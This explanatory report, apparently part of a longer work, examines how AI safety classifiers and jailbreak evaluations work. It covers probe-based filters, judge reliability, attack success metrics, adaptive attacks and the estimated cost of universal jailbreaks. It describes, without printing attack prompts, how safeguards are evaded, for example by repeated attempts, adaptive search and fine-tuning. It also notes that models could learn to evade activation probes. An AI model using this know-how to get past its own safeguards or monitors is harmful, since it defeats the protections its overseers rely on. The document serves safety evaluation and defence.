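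For an open model with 27 billion weights, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A simple probe makes too many mistakes on single tokens, because one odd activation can push the score over the threshold and end a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

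z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

In use, they replaced this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

They also changed the loss to deal with a problem in the labels. Imagine two answers from the library's chatbot that open with the same description of the colonel's dinner party. One goes on to name the niece and the other describes the dessert. The first answer has the label "harmful" and the second "harmless", so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. That could be high enough to interrupt both. The new loss multiplies the error at each token by a weight

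rₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the token positions s in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1. If the averaged score is −4 during the opening and 3 at the niece's name, the name gets about 1,100 times as much weight as a token in the opening. The probe can then give the dinner party a low score without penalty. In the harmless answer, any token with a high score gets a large weight and a large error, so the probe learns to avoid false alarms.

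The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on

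0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the exchange would go through even though the probe's score alone is above the threshold.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's words more easily than its internal activations. The stored exchanges can't be used to test this claim, since nobody wrote them to defeat the probe. Red-teamers' attacks on the finished system provide better evidence.

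### How much the new system improved

The red-teamers had eight target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table gives the number of these vulnerabilities per million attempts. Compute use is relative to the team's own version of the first-generation system.

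| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the first generation. Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1% of the computation used to run Claude Opus 4.0. By comparison, a filter as large as the model it guards could double the computation for every answer.

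The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals relative to the 0.38 points measured in early 2025 on a different model and a small sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than 0.05%, so adding the probe saved a lot of money but slightly increased refusals.

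Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

One discovery is too few to show that the final system is stronger than the cascade before it. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the first generation's rate, one or none would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The rates are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed the test for the two cascades. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in the newer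 systems' favour.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports different figures: a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 attempts by red-teamers. These describe the cascade of two exchange classifiers, which was the main system when the team was still only exploring probes. The later version keeps those results and adds the system with the probe.

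### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even with a false positive rate as low as 0.05%, the likelihood that a blocked request is harmful depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful requests are.

Suppose that 10 of every million requests are harmful, and that the filter catches all ten. It also blocks 0.05% of the other 999,990, which is about 500. Of the 510 blocked requests, only 10 are harmful:

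10 / (10 + 500) ≈ 2%.

If 10 in every million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks all 10 along with about 500 harmless ones, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If 1,000 in every million were harmful, the same filter would block all 1,000 and about 500 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its blocks would be correct.

Even the companies can only estimate the true base rate, because they never learn what most users intended. For building a weapon, it is probably very low, so a single block is poor evidence against a user. It may justify withholding one answer, but it would be a bad reason to close an account or call the police.

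Repeated blocks are stronger evidence of misuse than a single block, which is why Anthropic suggested investigating accounts that keep setting off the classifiers. But harmless users can also be blocked repeatedly, because the classifiers' mistakes aren't random. A chemist who asks about the same family of compounds every day will set off the filter repeatedly for the same mistaken reason. If mistakes were random and 0.05% of harmless requests were blocked, only about 1 in 800 people who sent 100 harmless requests would have two or more blocked.

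### What the filters miss and who bears the errors

A filter can use only the text or activations it receives. An exchange classifier can read the request and the answer together, but it has no record of what the user has learned elsewhere and can't check what the user will do next.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe, and a company that builds a product on another developer's model usually receives just the text. Each probe is also specific to one model and one policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists both limits for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, and proposes, as a goal for future work, probes that users could redirect with a written instruction.

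A language model acting as judge labeled the passages in that study, and the researchers excluded unlabeled passages from both training and testing. If the judge skipped passages because they were hard to classify, the measured accuracy would overstate how well the filter handles such passages, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

It is also unclear how well these methods would work against a model that was trying to avoid detection. The probe for cyber misuse targets harm that a user asks for. Its developers are interested in using probe scores to guide a model's training, but they leave open whether the probe would still work afterwards. Rewarding a model for low scores could teach it to behave better, or it could change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the bad behaviour.

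A filter that misses a dangerous request may harm people who have never used the model, while one that blocks harmless requests mostly affects people whose work or studies resemble the forbidden topic. Sharma and colleagues measured wrongful blocking by the 2025 classifiers. In 1,000 everyday chats about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals across all traffic. They also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad test of academic knowledge and 26% of those in a much harder test written for experts.

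Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones had learned too little chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues report a much lower refusal rate across all traffic for the newer system. But that average mostly reflects people who never ask about chemistry, so a chemist deciding whether to rely on the model would need the rate for chemists.

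## Judging whether a response is a real failure

When red-teamers attacked Anthropic's classifiers, an answer that got through counted as a success only if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Many published jailbreak tests have instead counted any answer that isn't a refusal. This makes attacks look stronger than they are, because a model can answer without giving the attacker anything useful.

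### Answers that help nobody

Suppose a reader gets the library's chatbot to answer "Who killed the colonel?" If it says that the killer bore a grudge, it reveals nothing, because most of the characters bore one. Naming the butler reveals nothing either, because he is innocent. If it correctly names the niece, it breaks the library's rule, but the reader could have found the ending in an online encyclopedia in a minute.

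Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a published jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper showed the first part of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the answers in full. Most were vague or incoherent, and none of those they published contained usable information about explosives.

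Some test prompts labelled harmful don't ask for anything a model should refuse, so answering them isn't a real failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's rules. The original study reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without a jailbreak, but prompts like these make that rate less alarming than it looks.

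### Ways of judging

The easiest method is keyword matching. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Anyone can repeat the test and get the same result, but the program can't distinguish an evasive answer from a dangerous one. Some researchers have instead used moderation filters, which look for toxic language. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these filters can flag an offensive response that doesn't answer the question and miss a dangerous answer that is polite.

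Human grading is the usual standard, but it is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 responses, each rated by up to five people. The raters were not weapons experts, and only an expert could say whether instructions for a weapon would work.

Most researchers now ask a language model to be the judge. The simplest version asks for a single verdict. StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues built, gives the judge a rubric and calculates

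score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and a program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the library's chatbot answers, "It was a relative of the colonel's who had been in the greenhouse that night." The judge might give this 3 for being specific, which becomes 0.5, and 5 for being convincing, which becomes 1. The score is 1 × (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal would score 0. Keyword matching would count the answer as a complete success. The formula has no separate term for truth, so if the chatbot confidently but wrongly named the butler, a judge with no information about the book might give it full marks.

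Souly and colleagues tested the rubric by comparing several judges with the human labels on responses from 17 jailbreaks and four models. The middle column of the table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a 0-to-1 scoring scale. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

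| Judge | Difference from human score | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4, rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching overstated jailbreak success by almost half the scoring scale, and it tended to rank highest the jailbreaks that humans ranked low. StrongREJECT did best or nearly best on each measure, but its designers chose the questions and ran the comparison.

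StrongREJECT uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish. It also means that a high score can't show that a jailbreak gives an attacker more than a search engine would, which is one factor that a severity rating has to include.

### Jailbreaks that make the model worse

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks produce poor answers because they make the model less capable. A safety-trained model might score low because it is reluctant or because it is unable to answer well, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks must come from their effect on its ability. They also tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.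 In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in maths or biology, either by instructing them to or by fine-tuning them, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers back. They defined the jailbreak tax as

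(accuracy of the unprotected model − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy of the unprotected model,

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. One jailbreak had a tax of 91% on school maths problems for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The model could originally solve 93.9% of them, so it was left solving about 8%.

Other jailbreaks had almost no tax, which shows that the refusal training had not damaged the model's maths. A jailbreak's success rate was also a poor predictor of its tax, since two jailbreaks that prevented refusals equally often could leave the model with very different abilities.

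A model taught to refuse arithmetic is an artificial case, so Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused these problems because of its existing safety training. As a control, they rewrote the problems again to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude could solve in that form. Two of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

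They found no sign that the tax was lower for larger Llama models, but newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% with no limit on how long it could think. This seems to be partly because stronger models can decode disguised requests that weaker ones can't.

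The method also helps explain the low figures. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a patient attacker would. The losses were still larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%.

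An attacker needs only one good jailbreak, however, and the strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's capability by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that developers should not count on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release. Their evidence comes only from Claude models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but it is enough to show that this loss is not a dependable safeguard.

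### How far judges disagree

Mu ran six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences would come from the method. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals. The second set is harder because it excludes refusals. It has 330 responses, 73 of which humans had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

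| Judge | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 89.5% | 93.0% |

JADES did best of the six judges on both sets. It splits the harmful question into smaller ones, scores the answer to each and adds up the scores, weighted by importance. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JADES and the first set come from the same researchers, which may have favoured JADES there, but it also did best on the second set. FORTRESS takes a similar approach, using yes-or-no questions that experts wrote for each prompt.

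The accuracy figures make the judges look better than they are. A judge that called every response in the second set a failed attack would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, which gives a single verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successful and that humans disagreed with about 30 of those verdicts. It also missed about 18 real successes. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so its overall success rate of 26% was close to the human figure of 22%, even though it was often wrong about which responses were harmful.

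*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses and found that four judges did little better than chance. On requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. The same classifier was right 88.3% of the time in Mu's first set.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of responses. The researchers labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed about just 1,437 of them. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left many misleading cases. The researchers also told people to mark a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT checks for useful information. Some of the "errors" are therefore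 disagreements about what counts as a failure.

The audit's warning about repeated attempts applies to any judge that sometimes flags harmless responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of them, and an attack makes 100 attempts at each request against a model that never gives a harmful answer. The attack will still appear to work on about 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

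Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Requiring several flagged responses before counting a request as broken helped more.

Judges also disagreed in *ShallowDefend* (2026), where their verdicts on the same responses were only moderately correlated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance but better at recognising explicit violence. A test that covers both may therefore be more trustworthy for explicit violence than for unsafe advice.

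### When the judge changes the ranking

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran the same 250 attack prompts on seven small open models and judged the responses in two ways. A program looked for refusal phrases and treated very short responses as refusals. A language model sorted the responses into fully harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. These are the percentages for three of the models:

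| Model | Keyword judge | Fully or partly harmful | Fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked worst of the seven models according to the keyword judge, second best when partly harmful answers counted as failures, and best when only fully harmful ones did. This is partly because the keyword judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1-8B often wrote "I can't" with a curly one, so the judge missed those refusals. They made up at least 49 of the 102 responses it counted as failures. Without them, the model's failure rate would be about 21%.

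The language model judge's verdicts aren't a reliable replacement. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked them against a proper set of human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge also saw only the first 500 characters of each response. The comparison is better evidence that rankings depend on the judge than that any of these models is safer than another.

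Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with the formula

expected measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)).

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look safer. Suppose each model gives harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Researchers can avoid this error by checking the judge separately on each model, but they rarely do.

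### Subtracting the score under attack

MLCommons compares each model with itself. Its jailbreak test, still a draft, starts with 1,200 ordinary prompts on twelve kinds of hazard and measures the share of responses that are safe. It then rewrites the prompts using known jailbreaks and has the same judge assess the new responses. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the difference the Resilience Gap:

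gap = safe rate on ordinary prompts − safe rate under attack.

The average safe rate across 39 open models fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and all 39 did worse.

Subtracting the safe rate under attack from the ordinary safe rate shows how much the attacks add to a model's existing problems, but the gap can be small because the model was already doing badly. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve hazards, at 6.4 points, but its safe rate was only 59.3% ordinarily and 52.9% under attack, the lowest of the twelve under attack. MLCommons therefore reports both rates along with the gap.

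The judge is a bigger problem. When Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 labelled examples that they had adapted with the jailbreaks, it rated 17.1% of harmful responses as safe and 29.7% of safe ones as harmful. If those rates held in the main test, a model that gave no harmful answers under attack would have a safe rate of only 70.3%. That is almost 10 points below the average on ordinary prompts, so false alarms alone could produce about half of the reported gap. Using the same judge before and after the attack doesn't remove this error if the judge is less accurate on responses to jailbreaks.

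Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished version. They also say the result doesn't measure risk, since an attacker only has to succeed once. The score gives every jailbreak equal weight, so weak ones raise the average.

### Three counts of the same attacks

An attack success rate also depends on what the testers count. Suppose the library's red team tries each of ten jailbreaks once on each of 100 forbidden questions, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Each jailbreak works on eight questions, and no two work on the same one, so 80 attempts succeed. The success rate is 8% if the team counts attempts, but 80% if it counts questions on which at least one jailbreak worked.

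- Per attempt, the success rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.
- Per request, it is 80 out of 100, because at least one jailbreak worked on 80 of the questions.
- None of the jailbreaks is universal, since the best of them works on only 8% of the questions and the usual cut-off is 75%.

The library could truthfully advertise the 8%, but a critic could also truthfully say that its safeguard fails on four questions out of five. The critic's figure is the useful one for a reader who wants one ending and is willing to try ten methods. A reader who wants every ending would have to find the right jailbreak for each book.

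Now suppose that nine of the jailbreaks never work and the tenth works on 80 questions. The success rates are still 8% per attempt and 80% per request, even though the tenth is a universal jailbreak, and anyone who learns it can get answers to most of the questions with no further effort.

Researchers have sometimes compared success rates that were counted differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful if any of 392 attempts at a request worked, but gave the rival only one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

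They also tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave an older Llama model 160 prompts, 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on the same model. The two tests used slightly different judges, but that sophisticated attack may have added very little.

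In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI ranks four leading models by its estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Unlike the percentage of attempts that succeed, this cost can include the work of finding a jailbreak that keeps working.

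## Searching for failures, and what testers have found

How hard it is to break a model's safeguards depends on who is looking for a jailbreak, what access they have and how long they keep trying. Published results for recent models range from safeguards failing completely after 15 minutes' work to no universal jailbreak among 1,500 different attacks.

### Who looks for failures

A developer's own staff can attack a model before release, with full knowledge of its safeguards. But they may miss the same weaknesses as the colleagues who built it, so developers also hire contractors and pay bounties to outsiders, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Public contests draw more people. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests, lists 19 contests since September 2024, in which the company has paid over $1 million in prizes.

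Some governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team reports the attacks it finds to the developers and helps them fix the weaknesses. Davies mentioned that the team had done this with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers.

Other attackers are programs. Typically, one language model writes an attack, reads the target's answer and rewrites the attack. Testers use an attacking model with its refusal training removed, because a model that refused to write attacks would be useless. AI agents can now devise new automated attacks. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) covers training such attackers with reinforcement learning.

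Some testers have a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan sells security testing and protective software for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about jailbreaks. Developers have the opposite interest when they publish tests of their own models. AISI is a government body and FAR.AI is a nonprofit, though AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation for much of its work. Outsiders can correct for such interests only if the tester publishes enough detail to check. Gray Swan has a good reason for keeping its test questions private, which is to keep them out of training data, but outsiders then have to take more on trust.

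### Levels of access

An attacker with more access has more ways to attack. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Type requests and read the answers |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests automatically, write the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation and, with some providers, write the start of the model's answer |
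| API with probabilities | Also see how likely the model was to choose each token |
| Fine-tuning service | Train a private copy of the model on the developer's servers |
| Full weights | Run the model without outside filters, read its activations and train it without limits |

The curious reader at the library has access only to ordinary chat, but a programmer with an API account can run an attack program overnight. This takes little skill if somebody else wrote the program.

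The risk from fine-tuning services is easy to overlook because the developer keeps the weights and the service seems harmless. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all vulnerable to fine-tuning that made them comply with harmful requests. Newer models have replaced those tested, but any developer that sells fine-tuning has to guard against the same attack.

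AISI found that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and Davies said there had been much less progress in protecting the open models.

### Why fixed lists of attacks overstate safety

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to replay a stored list of attacks. A developer can run the same list on every new version and quickly see whether an old weakness has come back. But the score is not a reliable measure of how well the model would hold up against human attackers.

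Suppose the library keeps the 200 prompts that have ever got its chatbot to name a murderer. The staff train the chatbot on all of them, test it again and find that none works. The result is accurate, but a reader who wants the ending will see which questions the chatbot blocks and try something else. Tests built from published attacks have the same problem on a larger scale, because those attacks worked on older models and developers have had time to train against them.

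An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had overcome all 12 defences it examined. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences add protective wording to the prompt. An adaptive search succeeded against them over 95% of the time, whereas stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

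Nasr and colleagues think researchers should have expected this. In earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs such as images altered to fool a classifier, small variations on known attacks regularly broke new defences. Researchers learned to design an attack for each defence. Those who moved on to language models mostly went back to using fixed lists of attacks, or ran a general attack program without adapting it to the defence.

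A program that needed little compute could break an image classifier far more effectively than any person could. With language models, attack programs are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people still often beat them. Nasr and colleagues therefore also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including those in which the stored attacks never worked. A thorough test needs people as well as programs, which makes it expensive, and that probably explains why lists of stored attacks are popular.

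These results don't show that a criminal with a small budget could break a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also attacked each defence by itself, while a large developer uses several together. Some of the 12 defences also guard against a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Testers have to count attempts, hours or dollars to find out how hard a deployed model is to break.

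### What repeated attempts add

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 attempts will therefore probably fail against someone willing to try 300 times.

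By the same formula, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%. Having to make ten times as many attempts would discourage a person who types each one by hand. It may not matter much to someone running a program, unless the developer notices the first few hundred failures and closes the account.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Many are near-duplicates, and a model that refuses a request in one wording will probably refuse it in a slightly different one. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always work and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but someone who repeats a single request 300 times has a 1% chance of getting an answer, not the 95% they would have if attempts were independent. Whenever p varies between requests and the attacker keeps repeating the same one, a calculation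 from the average p overestimates the chance of success.

An adaptive attacker, by contrast, uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, so p rises over time and the formula gives too low an answer.

The safeguard can also change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biology safeguards vary from day to day. SecureBio takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards. The number of tries an attack needs might therefore rise or fall sharply within days.

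The formula also takes for granted that the attacker can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI says the 40-fold rise in that time that Davies described, from ten minutes to over seven hours, was for biological misuse. Its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Davies explained that his team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes covered little more than trying it out. Breaking the later model took much longer, presumably because the known attacks no longer worked. If nobody had published that first attack, the earlier model might have lasted for hours, and the improvement would have looked much smaller. But real attackers can also use published attacks, so blocking them is still useful.

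The times also vary by company. When AISI attacked the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. General ability explains little of the variation in resistance. In the attack competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of it (R² = 0.097).

AISI's hours are also hard to compare across years. The team has attacked models for two years, and Davies said that its methods become more sophisticated whenever the defences do. Seven hours in 2025 may therefore represent more progress by the defenders than seven hours would have in 2023. A novice working alone might need weeks or might never succeed, but would need only minutes if a specialist posted a working attack online.

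Staff hours will be a less informative measure as programs take over the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, the attacker mainly pays for computing power and access to the model, which are better measured in money.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI did this for its leaderboard in July 2026. Its testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

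An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and ran the full set only for those that again succeeded at least half the time.

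| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yielded no universal jailbreak. About 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both sets of attacks did best on the same models and in the same areas, which suggests the expert did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

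These counts are probably too low. When people checked a sample of the verdicts, they found that the automatic judges had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes.

The average cost is simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to find it first. Eighteen variations on a single idea are harder to stumble upon than 18 unrelated weaknesses, just as one large needle in a haystack is harder to find than 18 scattered ones. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report therefore gives a second estimate, which in simplified notation is

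cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r.

In this formula, c is the cost of one attempt, and s is the share of attacks that pass a quick screen of eight requests. An attack that passes is tested on 103 requests in all, enough to distinguish an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. The attacker expects to go through n attacks before finding a universal one, and r is a factor of at least 1 that raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

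If one attack in ten passes the screen, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack on average, instead of 103. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro for cyber misuse costs $581 with the screen and about $6,200 without it. The same safeguard can therefore look ten times stronger when the attacker doesn't use the screen.

By this second method, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the area, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The "under $300" figure for Gemini therefore holds only for the simpler average. The order of the models stays the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

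Those ranges leave out biology, where none of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, even on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four areas. This fits AISI's finding that a model's resistance depends heavily on where its developer has put the effort.

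### What "more than $14,000" means

For the models on which testers found no universal attack, FAR.AI gives about $14,200 as a lower limit on what an attacker should expect to pay. It gets this figure by using the repeated-attempts formula in reverse. If 0.3% of all the random attacks the program could build were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 and finding no universal ones would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, and they convert that limit into dollars.

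The limit depends on how long the testers searched. It is the same $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of them is strongest. It also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and leaves out the cost of the attacker's time.

Every attack in FAR.AI's test was fixed in advance. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test, because it left out attacks that try something, observe the refusal and adjust. FAR.AI's report acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and names AISI's automated attack from February as one it excluded. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Because the test excluded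 adaptive attacks, attackers may be able to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for a price it could not reveal.

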